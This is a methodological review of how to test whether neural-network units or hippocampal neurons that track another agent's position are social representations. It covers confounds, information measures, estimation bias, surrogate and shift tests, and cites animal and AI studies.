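# Units tuned to another agent's position: how to tell whether they are social representations

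## What is claimed when a unit is called social

A social place cell is a neuron that fires when another individual, rather than the animal itself, is in a particular place. Neuroscientists first gave the name to cells in the hippocampus, a brain structure that mammals use to navigate and to remember events. Researchers have since reported similar activity in artificial neural networks trained on tasks with several agents, and some of them have kept the name. The name suggests that the cell or unit represents the other agent, but the basic measurement shows only that its activity varies with the other agent's position. This can happen for non-social reasons. For example, two people who share a narrow kitchen rarely stand at the stove together, so a record of where one of them is is also a rough record of where the other is not.

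### Units, tuning and place cells

An artificial neural network consists of many simple elements called units. At each time step, a unit takes in numbers from the network's inputs and from other units, multiplies each by a weight adjusted during training, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activity. Neurons instead send out brief electrical spikes, which experimenters usually count and report as a firing rate. The difference matters little for the study of tuning, since activity and firing rate are both single numbers that change from moment to moment as an agent moves.

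A unit's tuning is how its activity varies, on average, with something in the world. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) defines the tuning function as the expected activity r at each value of a variable x, or f(x) = E[r | x]. To measure tuning to position, an experimenter divides the floor into small squares and makes a map of the unit's average activity while the agent was in each one. If the map is flat, the unit has no tuning to position, and if it has one bright patch, the unit is active mainly when the agent is there. The averages also include the effects of anything else that varied while the agent was in a given square, such as its speed, its goal or a companion's position, and the map does not show these effects separately.

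The best-known neurons with such a patch are place cells, which John O'Keefe recorded in the 1970s from the hippocampus of rats moving freely on a platform. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* recounts that each cell preferred a particular location, its place field, and that a new set of cells began to fire when the rat moved elsewhere. O'Keefe suggested that an observer could work out where the rat was from the activity of these cells alone. Place fields are allocentric, meaning they are tied to a spot in the room rather than to a direction or distance from the animal's body.

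In January 2018 two groups reported hippocampal neurons whose firing varied with the position of another animal. Danjo, Toyoizumi and Fujisawa, in *Spatial representations of self and other in the hippocampus*, recorded from rats that had to watch another rat run through a T-shaped maze. Omer, Maimon and colleagues (2018), in *Social place-cells in the bat hippocampus*, recorded from bats that had to copy another bat's flight, and their title gave the cells the name "social place-cells". Ray, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal coding of identity, sex, hierarchy, and affiliation in a social group*, later studied a larger group, a bat colony, and found neurons that encoded the bat's own position together with the positions and identities of several others.

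People who build artificial networks took up the idea. Redman, Acosta and colleagues, in *Not so griddy*, trained networks to track two moving agents and modelled the target outputs on social place cells, so a response to both agents was part of the design. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, trained agents to search mazes together and reported that units tuned to the partner's location arose during learning. They described these units as artificial social place cells and, after disabling some of them, concluded that such representations are "causally required for coordination", which is a much stronger claim than that the units respond to the partner's location.

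### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose that two agents move in one space, which could be a room, a maze or a grid on a screen. One of them is the self, the agent whose network a researcher examines. The other is the partner, whether it helps, competes or just wanders around. Write s for the self's position, p for the partner's position and r for the activity of one unit in the self's network. The remaining features of the situation, such as the self's goal, the time since the trial began and the reward on offer, are the task variables. Someone who calls the unit social may then mean any of four things:

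1. The activity r correlates with p. A recording of the unit alongside the partner's movements can establish this.
2. The activity r depends on p even with s and the task variables held fixed. Evidence comes from statistical controls or, better, from a task in which p varies while everything else stays put.
3. The network uses that dependence. To show this a researcher has to interfere, by ablation (removing or overwriting chosen units) or by editing the activity so that it matches a different partner position, and then look for a change in what the agent predicts or does.
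4. The use amounts to treating the partner as an agent. Behavioural tests bear on this, especially tests that change what the partner wants or can see, or that replace it with an object moving in the same way.

A partner-correlated unit is one whose activity varies with p, for whatever reason. A partner-tuned unit is one whose activity still varies with p when s and the task variables are held fixed. The term "social representation" is best reserved for a partner-tuned signal that the network uses to predict or respond to the partner as an agent.

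"Correlates" here covers any statistical dependence. A unit that is active only when the partner is in the middle of a corridor may have no linear correlation with p, but it is clearly tuned to p.

The gap between correlation and dependence is easiest to see with numbers. Take a corridor with a left and a right end, and a unit with activity 1 when the self is at the left end and 0 when it is at the right. Nothing about the partner enters into it. Now let the task reward the agents for standing at opposite ends, and suppose that they manage this 90 per cent of the time, with each agent at each end equally often. The unit's average activity is 0.9 when the partner is on the right and 0.1 when the partner is on the left. That would be a very respectable social tuning curve. But with the self kept at the left end the activity is 1 wherever the partner goes. More generally, if r depends on s alone,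 then

E[r | p] = Σₛ P(s | p) E[r | s],

and this average can vary with p as soon as the task makes some self positions more likely than others for a given partner position.

A search for partner tuning can also miss a unit that depends on the partner's position. If both agents move independently between the two ends, a unit that is active only when they are at the same end has an average activity of 0.5 wherever the partner is. But when the self is at the left end, the unit's activity rises from 0 to 1 as the partner arrives from the right. Each of the four claims therefore requires stronger evidence than the one before, but a unit can satisfy the claim about dependence without showing any correlation in the overall average.

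Dependence on p also comes in several forms, not all of which fit the name "social place cell". Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Multiplexed representation of others in the hippocampal CA1 subfield of female mice*, found that most of the cells they studied represented the position of others relative to the observing mouse. Such a cell passes the test for dependence, because moving the partner while the self stands still changes the relative position. However, its field moves with the observer instead of staying fixed in the room. O’Keefe and Krupic (2021), in *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, raise the further possibility that a unit is an ordinary place cell, which fires for the animal's own location but at a rate that varies with the other animal's position. They point out that the observer bat stayed in one location while it watched the other fly, which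 makes it impossible to distinguish such a cell from one that represents the other bat's place. Both readings are compatible with real sensitivity to the partner, but they differ on what the unit would do if the self moved.

Whether the network uses a tuned unit is a further question. Kriegeskorte and Wei call the tuning curve a descriptive tool and warn against mistaking it for a computational mechanism. A unit may be strongly tuned to p but have outgoing connections too weak to affect anything, or a dozen other units may carry the same information, so that losing it has no noticeable effect. Evidence from other kinds of tuning is mixed. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews work on networks that classify inputs, in which removing single units suggested that the highly selective ones were no more important than the rest, and perhaps less. It also cites a study in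 which removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. Selectivity is therefore a poor guide to importance without a test in the network being studied.

A network may use a signal about a partner's position without representing the partner as an agent. A robot goalkeeper needs the position of the ball, and ablating the units that carry it would impair the robot's play, but that would not show that the robot represents the ball as an agent. A network can treat a partner the same way, as an object with a position and a velocity. Representing an agent requires more, though exactly what is partly a philosophical question. The usual candidates involve predictions that depend on the partner's goals or on what it has been able to see.

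These distinctions matter when inspecting an artificial agent, for example before it works alongside people. Suppose the inspector finds a unit that follows a person's position and builds a monitor on it. If the unit is only partner-correlated, the monitor may fail without warning when the task changes. If the unit is partner-tuned but the network does not use it, deleting it will not impair the agent's ability to track the person. If the network uses the signal only to avoid collisions, the unit is not evidence that the agent anticipates what people want or that it could exploit them. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses the same problem for deception. Parts of the human prefrontal cortex are active when people deceive, yet researchers still debate whether those areas cause the behaviour. The paper also warns that researchers who have not understood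 a model's behaviour well enough may assume that it works as a person would, an assumption the word "social" seems likely to encourage.

### Rival explanations of a correlation with the partner's position

A map of a unit's response r against the partner's position p looks much the same whether the unit responds to the partner or to something that changes along with the partner. The main alternative explanations are listed below, with examples from animal studies in which researchers have had to deal with them.

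- The self's own position. If walls, turn-taking or a reward rule tie s to p, an ordinary place cell for the self acquires an apparent field for the partner, as in the corridor example. Danjo and colleagues made this their null hypothesis and calculated what the firing would look like if it depended on the observing rat's position alone.
- The self's next move or goal. Where the partner goes often determines where the self should go. In the rat maze, the other rat's side determined which side held the reward, so a cell that fires ahead of the observer's own left turns would also appear to follow the other rat. When Danjo and colleagues compared two versions of the task with opposite rules, they classified more than four times as many cells by the observer's own goal as by the other rat's position.
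- Elapsed time. A partner that sets off at a definite moment and travels at a steady speed is, in effect, a clock, and a unit that responds a fixed time after departure will seem to have a field along the route. Omer and colleagues argue that pure timing would produce matching fields on flights to both landing sites, whereas nearly all of their cells had a field on one side only. They leave open that the cells combine the side with the time since takeoff.
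- Reward expectation. If the partner's arrival somewhere means that food is coming, a unit that tracks expected reward will become more active as the partner gets close. O’Keefe and Krupic list several rat studies in which hippocampal firing varied with the value of a reward. Artificial agents that learn by trial and error from rewards often have to estimate future reward anyway, so units of this sort are to be expected in them.
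- Gaze. A self that turns to follow the partner changes its head direction, and everything in its view, as p changes. Omer and colleagues put a motion sensor on the observer's head to check for this. An artificial agent with a forward-facing camera has the same problem, since turning towards the partner also brings a different stretch of wall into the picture.
- Distance to a wall. Some neurons and units respond near boundaries, and Redman and colleagues found stronger responses of this kind in networks that tracked two agents than in networks that tracked one. If the self has to squeeze against the wall whenever the partner comes down a passage, the self's distance to the wall will vary with p.

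Several of these can operate at once, and controlling for one may not control for the others. For instance, holding s fixed does not control for elapsed time.

The remaining rival explanation is that the unit responds to any moving object. Unlike the others, it can be true of a partner-tuned unit, since r may depend on p but depend just as much on the position of a trolley. It challenges the claim about agency. The evidence from bats is mixed. Omer and colleagues moved plastic objects about the size of a bat along the same routes and found cells that represented the objects' positions, some of which also represented the other bat. O’Keefe and Krupic put the share of conspecific-responsive cells that also responded to objects at 65 per cent, while Omer and colleagues stress that the maps for the bat and for the objects differed. *Hippocampal representation during collective spatial behaviour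 in bats* (Forli and Yartsev, 2023) reports that, in groups of bats, many neurons responded to the presence of another bat at a landing site but typically not to that of an object.

A difference in response between a bat and a plastic object would still not show that a neuron is social. The demonstrator bat gave off sonar clicks as it flew, and the object on its pole did not, so sound alone could explain the difference.

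## Measuring how strongly a unit is tuned to each agent

Most claims about social units start from a record of the self's position, the partner's position and the unit's activity at every time step. Researchers turn this record into maps and then turn the maps into scores, losing some information each time.

### Maps from a single record

The self map gives the unit's average activity for each square, or bin, of the floor that the self visited. Fang and colleagues write this average as

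R(i, j) = S(i, j) / O(i, j),

where S is the summed activity for the bin in column i and row j, and O is the time spent there. Bins that the agent never entered stay blank. Without the division, any corner where the agent lingered would look like a place field. The partner map uses the same activity values but sorts them by the partner's bin.

Bin sizes vary between studies. Redman and colleagues used a 20 by 20 grid for their networks and did not smooth the maps. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in people playing a chase game on a screen. They used a 6 by 6 grid with light smoothing and made separate maps for the player's avatar, the prey and the predator.

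Each of these maps averages over the other agents. The joint map keeps both positions, with one average, E[r | s, p], for every pair. The self map is a weighted average of it:

E[r | s] = Σₚ P(p | s) E[r | s, p].

Joint maps need a lot of data. On a 20 by 20 grid, each agent can be in any of 400 bins, which makes 160,000 pairs of positions. Redman and colleagues built their maps from 1,000 paths of 20 steps each, and those 20,000 steps could cover at most an eighth of the pairs.

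Another option, which needs fewer bins, is the relative map. It sorts the activity by p − s, the partner's position relative to the self. It spans twice the range along each axis, so it has only about four times as many bins as a single-agent map. But Redman and colleagues point out that the map averages over many different pairs of positions that share the same relative position. Coverage is also uneven, because the agents reach the outermost bins only when they stand in opposite corners.

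The two-ended corridor shows what each map picks up. Suppose that both agents now move independently and spend half their time at each end.

| The unit is active when | Self map (left, right) | Partner map (left, right) | Relative map (partner to the left, same end, partner to the right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the self is at the left end | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| the partner is at the left end | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
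| both are at the same end | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |

The same-end unit's tuning shows clearly in the relative map but not in either single-agent map. However, the relative map also slopes for the first unit, which isn't tuned to the partner. If the partner is to the right, the self must be at the left end, so relative position carries information about s even when the agents move independently. A sloping relative map is therefore weak evidence of sensitivity to the partner unless the self map or the joint map supports it.

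### Spatial information

To compare hundreds of units, researchers need to reduce each map to a number. A common choice for place cells comes from Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*:

I = Σᵢ pᵢ (λᵢ/λ) log₂(λᵢ/λ).

Here pᵢ is the share of time the animal itself (not its partner) spends in place i, λᵢ is the cell's average firing rate there, and λ is its overall average rate. The result is in bits per spike, and multiplying it by λ gives bits per second.

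Suppose an animal visits four places equally often, and a cell fires at rates of 4, 0, 0 and 0 in them. The overall rate is 1, so the first place contributes ¼ × 4 × log₂ 4 = 2. The others contribute nothing, because x log x goes to zero as x does. The score is 2 bits per spike. One spike narrows four equally likely places down to one, as two yes-or-no questions would. If the cell fires at the same rate everywhere, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the score is 0 bits.

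Skaggs and colleagues derived the formula by dividing time into intervals so short that the cell fires either once or not at all. The probability of a spike in place i is then λᵢ times the length of the interval. They put these probabilities into the general definition of mutual information and dropped the negligible terms. They note that the formula works for any variable or combination of variables, not just the animal's own location, so summing over the partner's places gives a partner score.

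But the formula can fail for many artificial units, because their activity, unlike a firing rate, can be negative. Subtracting 1 from each rate in the example gives 3, −1, −1 and −1. The overall mean is then zero, so the formula divides by zero. Even when the mean is positive, a negative average in any one place makes a logarithm undefined. Redman and colleagues could use the formula because their units output zero when their summed input is negative. The bottleneck layer in Fang and colleagues' network is linear, so its units can have negative activity.

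One workaround is to shift each unit's activity until its lowest value is zero. Unfortunately the score depends heavily on the baseline. Adding 1 to each rate in the example, for 5, 1, 1 and 1, cuts the score from 2 bits to about 0.45, although the map has the same shape. A safer measure is the share of the unit's variance that lies between places,

η² = Σᵢ pᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / Var(r),

where Rᵢ is the average activity in place i and R̄ the overall average. Shifting or rescaling the activity leaves η² unchanged. The other common substitute is mutual information computed directly from the activity values.

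### Mutual information with each agent's position

The mutual information between activity and self position is

I(r; s) = Σ P(r, s) log₂ [P(r, s) / (P(r) P(s))],

with the sum running over every combination of activity level and self bin. It measures how much, on average, one reading of the unit reduces uncertainty about where the self is. Replacing s with p gives I(r; p). Negative activity causes no difficulty, because only the probabilities of the levels enter the formula and not their values.

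Mutual information also picks up tuning that a map of average activity misses. For example, a unit's activity might always be 0.5 when the partner is on the left, and flip at random between 0 and 1 when the partner is on the right. Its partner map is flat, but a single reading is enough to tell which side the partner is on, so I(r; p) is 1 bit.

A researcher can plot each unit as a point, with I(r; s) on one axis and I(r; p) on the other, as Fang and colleagues did. Units tuned mainly to the self lie near the first axis, and units tuned mainly to the partner lie near the second. Units with two high scores lie near the diagonal, far from the origin. The same-end unit sits at the origin with the untuned units because its activity carries no information about either position alone, although it carries one bit about the two together.

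A preference index compresses the two scores into one. A simple version is

[I(r; p) − I(r; s)] / [I(r; p) + I(r; s)],

which runs from −1 for a unit with only self information to +1 for a unit with only partner information. It is unreliable for weakly tuned units, where scores of 0.01 and 0.00 bits are enough to produce an extreme value.

Chericoni and colleagues instead used the difference between a neuron's self tuning and its prey tuning. They measured tuning strength for each agent as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the neuron's map, divided it by the average strength across all neurons for that agent, and subtracted the prey result from the self result. Scores can go beyond +1 and −1, which they describe as the values for a neuron tuned to only one agent. For example, a neuron with three times the average self tuning and no prey tuning scores +3. The scaling also hides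 any overall difference in tuning strength between the agents. If self tuning were ten times stronger than prey tuning throughout the population, the typical neuron would still score about zero.

### From scores to named cell types

Drawing a cut-off line across each axis of the scatter plot will divide any population that is spread out widely enough into four types: place cells, social place cells, mixed cells and untuned cells. Suppose that the units are scattered evenly over a square, from 0 to 1 bit on both axes, with no clusters. A cut-off of 0.25 bits on each axis makes 56 per cent of them mixed, 19 per cent place cells, 19 per cent social place cells and 6 per cent untuned. A cut-off of 0.5 bits puts a quarter of them in each type. With either cut-off, a bar chart would show that the "social" units have high partner information and low self information, because they were selected that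 way.

Cut-offs matter this much in practice too. In *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans*, Zhang, Donoghue and colleagues (2026) found that rodent studies had used spatial information thresholds from 0.25 to 0.5 bits per spike. In their human recordings, 10.1 per cent of neurons passed the lower threshold and 0.34 per cent the higher, a thirtyfold difference. The choice of measure also matters. In rats, 57.5 per cent of neurons passed both the 0.25-bit threshold and a test based on analysis of variance, which compares variation between places with variation within them. Another 26 per cent passed only the variance test, and 9.4 per cent only the threshold. Zhang and colleagues explain that spatial information is higher when a neuron's peak firing is high relative to its average, while analysis of variance gives higher scores to neurons that fire consistently from one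 trial to the next.

Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells*, applied four published criteria to the same recordings from mice. The criteria gave very different numbers of place cells, and the sets of cells overlapped little. In simulations, where the right answer was known, one criterion missed every place field narrower than 40 centimetres or wider than 160 centimetres on a two-metre track. Neuroscientists have studied the ordinary place cells tested here for decades, so there is little reason to expect better agreement on social place cells.

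Researchers can test whether separate types exist without choosing a cut-off by examining the shape of the preference index's distribution. If self and partner populations are distinct, the distribution should have two peaks. The Hartigan dip test measures how far a sample departs from the closest single-peaked distribution. Chericoni and colleagues applied it to their index for each pair of agents and found no sign of two peaks (p = 0.99 throughout), so the neurons seem to form a continuum.

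The test can still miss two small groups at the extremes if there are many weakly tuned neurons near zero. It would also miss a cluster of strongly mixed units, because they have the same index as units with no tuning. It is better to look for clusters in the full scatter plot as well, for instance by fitting models with one, two or more groups and comparing how well each predicts units left out of the fit. An algorithm such as k-means can't show whether clusters exist, since it returns however many the user requests. Even a good fit with several groups is not conclusive, because the scores cannot fall below zero, and a smooth population may pile up along the axes and look like two groups.

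### Limited data and the size of the bins

Estimates of mutual information tend to be too high. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* attributes this to noise in limited data, combined with the fact that information cannot be negative. A unit with random activity will, by chance, be slightly more active in some bins than in others, and any such difference counts as information. *Temporal coding of echo spectral shape in the bat auditory cortex* likewise notes that a neuron firing at random appears to carry information about the stimulus when there are few trials.

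A standard approximation for the size of the bias is

(A − 1)(B − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

for A activity levels, B position bins and N independent samples. With ten levels, 400 bins and 20,000 samples, a unit of pure noise scores about 0.13 bits. On a 6 by 6 grid it scores about 0.01. Successive time steps are not independent, because agents move gradually, so the true bias is usually larger than the formula suggests.

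The bias affects both scores, so a noise unit falls at about (0.13, 0.13) on the scatter plot and counts as mixed if the cut-off is low. If the partner covers more of the floor than the self does, B is larger for the partner and the noise units shift towards the "social" side.

Coarser bins reduce the bias but lose spatial detail. In the earlier example, merging the four places into two halves changes the rates from 4, 0, 0 and 0 to 2 and 0, and lowers the spatial information from 2 bits to 1. Finer bins can give a high score to a unit that is active at only a single time step. If there are 400 equally visited bins, that unit scores log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits per spike. Redman and colleagues warn of such single-bin responses in their own relative maps, and add that uneven coverage can inflate the score further. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same bins and similar amounts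 of data.

Researchers can also estimate the bias and subtract it. According to *Hippocampal Representation of Touch-Guided Behavior in Rats*, one such correction should have at least two to four times as many trials as the variable has values. By that rule, a 400-bin map needs 800 to 1,600 independent samples. Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, developed corrections for calcium imaging, a way of filming neural activity in which signals are rare and the bias is especially bad. Artificial units that are silent most of the time probably need similar care. With a network, however, the simplest remedy is to run it longer and check that the scores have stopped falling.

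### What a high partner score leaves open

We cannot tell why r follows p from I(r; p) alone, even with a perfect estimate. In the version of the corridor where the agents stand at opposite ends 90 per cent of the time, the unit that responds only to the self has a partner score of 0.53 bits. A unit that responds only to the partner, but gives the wrong reading at random 10 per cent of the time, can have the same partner map and score.

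Skaggs and colleagues recorded a cell that shows the problem. It carried 2.40 bits per second about the rat's location and 0.48 about its head direction, which on its own looks like modest tuning to direction. But location and direction together gave only 2.53, a gain over location alone that was well within the margin of error, so they concluded that the cell had no detectable directional tuning. The same comparison works for a partner. If s and p together give no more information than s alone, the partner score is redundant. The information from s and p together minus the information from s alone is the conditional mutual information.

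Comparing the self and partner scores is not enough, because the unit may be responding to something else. Suppose that food appears at either end of the corridor equally often, and that the partner goes to the end with the food 90 per cent of the time and the self 60 per cent. A unit that responds only to the location of the food then carries 0.53 bits of information about the partner's position and 0.03 bits about the self's. Its preference index is about 0.9, close to the maximum for a social unit.

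## Correlations that the task itself creates

A unit that tracks only an agent's own position can appear tuned to the partner's position when the task makes the two correlated. Researchers can try to correct for this statistically or by changing the task, but either method can fail.

### Three units in a corridor

The corridor is now divided into a left and a right half, and the agents are in opposite halves 90 per cent of the time. Unit A, the self-only unit from before, is on exactly when the self is on the left. Unit B is on exactly when the partner is on the left. Unit C, the same-end unit, is on when both agents are in the same half.

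Before anyone looks at the network, the partner's side is a coin toss, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. If A is on, the self is on the left, so the partner is on the right with probability 0.9. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

and it is the same if A is off. The other 0.53 bits are A's partner score. But an observer who can already see the self would learn nothing more about the partner by reading A. Conditional mutual information measures what a unit adds for such an observer:

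I(r; p | s) = Σₛ P(s) Σ P(r, p | s) log₂ [P(r, p | s) / (P(r | s) P(p | s))],

where the inner sum runs over every combination of activity level and partner position. In words, it is the mutual information between activity and partner position, computed separately for each self position and then averaged. For A it is zero, because A never changes while the self stays in one half. For B it is 0.47 bits, because seeing the self leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the partner and B removes all of it.

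Now let the agents move independently, and leave the units as they are.

| Task | Measure | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite halves 90% of the time | Average activity, partner left / right | 0.1 / 0.9 | 1 / 0 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| | Bits about p | 0.53 | 1 | 0 |
| | Bits about p beyond s | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Independent movement | Average activity, partner left / right | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
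| | Bits about p | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | Bits about p beyond s | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A is no longer tuned to the partner, while B's map is unchanged. C's partner map is flat in both tasks, and only the conditional measure detects its tuning. Conditioning on s can therefore reveal partner tuning as well as remove it.

### Holding the self's position fixed

Bos, Vinck and colleagues (2019), in *Multiplexing of Information about Self and Others in Hippocampal Ensembles*, encountered the confound in rats that sat in a cage beside a maze and watched a small remote-controlled robot. The robot's side of the maze indicated which of two wells would deliver a reward. The researchers trained a decoder, a program that guesses a variable from data, to tell periods with the robot from periods without it. The decoder was right 69 per cent of the time using hippocampal activity, 87 per cent using only the rat's position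 in its cage, and 88 per cent using both. The rats often settled down when there was no robot to watch, so much of the apparent neural response to the robot could have come from changes in the rats' own position.

When Bos and colleagues computed conditional mutual information given the rat's position, 157 of 605 neurons still carried significant information about the robot's position. The rat's position alone explained 13 per cent of the variance in the robot's position, and the rat's position and the neurons together explained 21 per cent. The gain is modest, but it is good evidence that the rat's own position does not fully explain the neurons' apparent tuning to the robot.

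The measure is only as accurate as the record of s. If a researcher treats the whole corridor as a single bin, self position is not held fixed, and A's conditional score rises back to 0.53 bits. Large bins cause a milder version of this error, because a place cell may respond to differences in self position within a bin, and those differences may correlate with the partner's position. Tracking errors and delays also leave some of the confound in place, as when a unit reflects where the self was half a second ago but the analysis conditions on where it is now.

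Smaller bins also increase the upward bias of mutual information. The bias applies within each self bin, where there are fewer samples, so the conditional estimate has roughly the ordinary bias multiplied by the number of self bins. With a 6 by 6 grid for each agent, ten activity levels and 20,000 independent samples, a unit of pure noise scores about 0.4 bits on the conditional measure, compared with 0.01 on the unconditional one. Bos and colleagues corrected their estimates for bias, and anyone who uses the measure on a network should do the same or collect much more data.

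### Surrogates and nested models

Another approach is to construct surrogate records in which the unit's activity depends only on s. A simple way to do this is to shuffle the unit's activity values among all the time steps at which the self was in a given bin, then repeat this for every bin. This preserves the self map but removes any further link with p. If the real partner map lies well outside the range of partner maps from many such shuffles, self position alone doesn't explain it.

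The shuffle changes nothing for unit A, because all its values within a bin are equal. For unit B in the correlated corridor, the real averages are 1 and 0, and the surrogate averages are 0.82 and 0.18. So a unit that responds only to the partner differs little from its own surrogates, and a noisy one could easily fail the test.

Danjo and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with 1,298 rat neurons and found that 85 per cent fired significantly more at some point along the other rat's route than the surrogates predicted. This rules out the observer's own position as the sole cause, but not the observer's goal, which the surrogates left out.

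Regression can handle several variables at once. A widely copied procedure comes from Hardcastle, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *A Multiplexed, Heterogeneous, and Adaptive Code for Navigation in Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, who studied neurons in a brain region that supplies the hippocampus with input. They modelled each neuron's firing rate as

rate = exp(w₁ + w₂ + …),

with one term for each variable in the model. Each term is a number that the fitting procedure learns for the variable's current bin, and the variables were the mouse's position, head direction and speed and the phase of a brain rhythm. The researchers fitted all fifteen combinations of the four. They started from the best model with one variable and added another only if it significantly improved predictions on data left out of the fit. In this way they assigned at least one variable to 617 of 794 neurons.

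To test for partner tuning, a researcher adds the partner's position to a model that already contains the subject's own position and the task variables. Chericoni and colleagues adapted this procedure to their chase game and found that 26 per cent of neurons tracked the prey that the player went on to catch. They needed a control like this because the prey fled by a fixed rule that made its position depend partly on that of the player's avatar.

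The nested model adds its terms inside the exponential, so it cannot represent a unit like C, which responds to a combination of positions. When the agents move independently, neither s nor p improves the prediction of C's activity, and the search stops at the first step. A joint term for s and p would fix this but would add many more parameters.

A poor model of the self can also produce false partner tuning. Suppose a unit responds to the self's position and heading, but the model includes only position. If the partner tends to be in front of the self, p helps predict heading, so adding it improves the model's predictions. A stepwise search can also mislead when s and p are nearly interchangeable, because the first step may select p by chance and s may then add too little to be included. Comparing the largest model fitted with and without p is safer. For artificial units, whose activity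 can be negative, least-squares regression can replace the model of spike counts.

### False tuning from slow drift

Standard significance tests assume that samples are independent. However, agents move gradually, and activity in brains and in networks with memory often changes gradually too. Two unrelated quantities that both drift will rise or fall together for long stretches. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical demonstration from 2021, in which the neuroscientist Guido Meijer found that 70 per cent of neurons recorded from the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

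The problem has cast doubt on many reports that neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, represent action values, the rewards an animal expects from each available action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random and paired them with action values from an unrelated simulation. A standard analysis classified 42 per cent of these neurons as action-value neurons, though a little under 10 per cent would be expected by chance. It also identified 42 per cent of simulated neurons that did represent action values, so it could not tell the two kinds apart.

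Real neurons gave similar results. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired simulated action values with recordings made for other purposes, from the motor cortex of a monkey and the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. The analysis identified 36 per cent of the motor cortex neurons and 23 per cent of the auditory cortex neurons as representing these values. Longer recordings do not help, because the threshold for significance falls as the number of trials grows, while the drift remains.

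Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared possible remedies on simulated sessions of 200 trials with ten slowly drifting cells that were unrelated to the behaviour. An ordinary regression test still found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Testing predictions on held-out data, as nested models do, gave little protection, because a slow trend carries over from the training data to the test data. When the held-out trials came from random moments, the cells appeared to predict behaviour in every simulation. When they came in continuous blocks, this still happened in 54 per cent of simulations for a behavioural variable that switched between two values and 92 per cent for one that varied smoothly.

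Shifting one record in time relative to the other works better. Many researchers use a circular shift, which moves the end of the record to the beginning, but this creates a sudden jump where the two ends meet. The jump makes the shifted record a worse predictor, so the real one looks better by comparison. A linear shift instead compares a central stretch of one record with earlier and later stretches of the other, and discards the rest. In Harris's simulations, the linear shift gave false positives in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. It detected real relationships in 100 per cent of cases for the switching variable and 89 per cent for the smooth one.

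Harris (2020) explains in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* that the linear test assumes one of the two records is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't depend on the time since the start. A record of agents that always set off from the same corners is not stationary.

A researcher with several sessions can test a correlation by pairing the activity in one session with the behaviour in another. Harris recommends at least five sessions, which allow 120 pairings. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied a test of this kind to an earlier set of rat recordings, the share of apparent action-value neurons fell from 32 to 3.6 per cent. The test also detected fewer of the simulated neurons that truly represented action values, 29 per cent instead of 42. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, which takes the other side of the dispute,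 agrees that slow fluctuations in both firing and value often make a genuine correlation hard to demonstrate.

Artificial networks suit this test well because a researcher can freeze the weights and run thousands of separate episodes. Swapping episodes also controls for elapsed time. If a unit only tracks time, its activity will fit the partner's path from another episode about as well as the partner's path from the same episode.

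However, neither shifting nor swapping removes the confound in the corridor. The self and the partner keep apart in every episode, so unit A's activity matches the partner's path from the same episode better than the partner's paths from other episodes. A would therefore pass both tests. One solution is to swap only between episodes in which the self took the same path, if there are enough of them.

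*A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries* (Harris, 2021) offers another solution, which allows for both drift and a confounder. Here, the test would take a unit's activity in one episode and subtract the part explained by a linear combination of the self's records from that episode and a second one. It would then check whether the partner's path from the first episode fits the remainder better than the partner's path from the second, and repeat this for all pairs of episodes. Both self records are needed because subtracting only the first would bias the comparison. The test requires the unit's activity to depend linearly on the self's record, but using a separate yes-or-no variable for each position bin removes most of that restriction.

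### Goals, gaze and plans

A statistical control can only account for variables that were recorded. The food unit described earlier carries 0.53 bits about the partner only because the partner usually goes to the food. Conditioning on the self's position lowers this only to 0.51 bits, which is higher than the conditional score in the original corridor for unit B, which is actually tuned to the partner. Conditioning on the food's location as well would reduce the food unit's score to zero.

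In a simulated world, the researcher can log everything outside the network, such as food and walls. Internal variables, such as the agent's own goal or planned route, are harder to account for. Bos and colleagues describe a version of this problem in animals. Hippocampal neurons sometimes fire in sequence when a rat is planning a path, before it moves. If a rat watches another rat run and imagines running the same way, an ordinary place cell could fire as the other rat passes through the cell's place field. Bos and colleagues suggest having the observer plan its path while the other rat is temporarily absent. If the neuron still fires, the observer's plan is enough to explain the firing.

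Gaze is easier to record but hard to separate from position. Chericoni and colleagues note that where people look is usually closely related to where they are in natural behaviour, and they tracked gaze along with the agents' positions. For an artificial agent with a forward-facing camera, heading belongs in the model for the same reason. An agent that receives a list of coordinates has no gaze in this sense, though it may still have something like attention.

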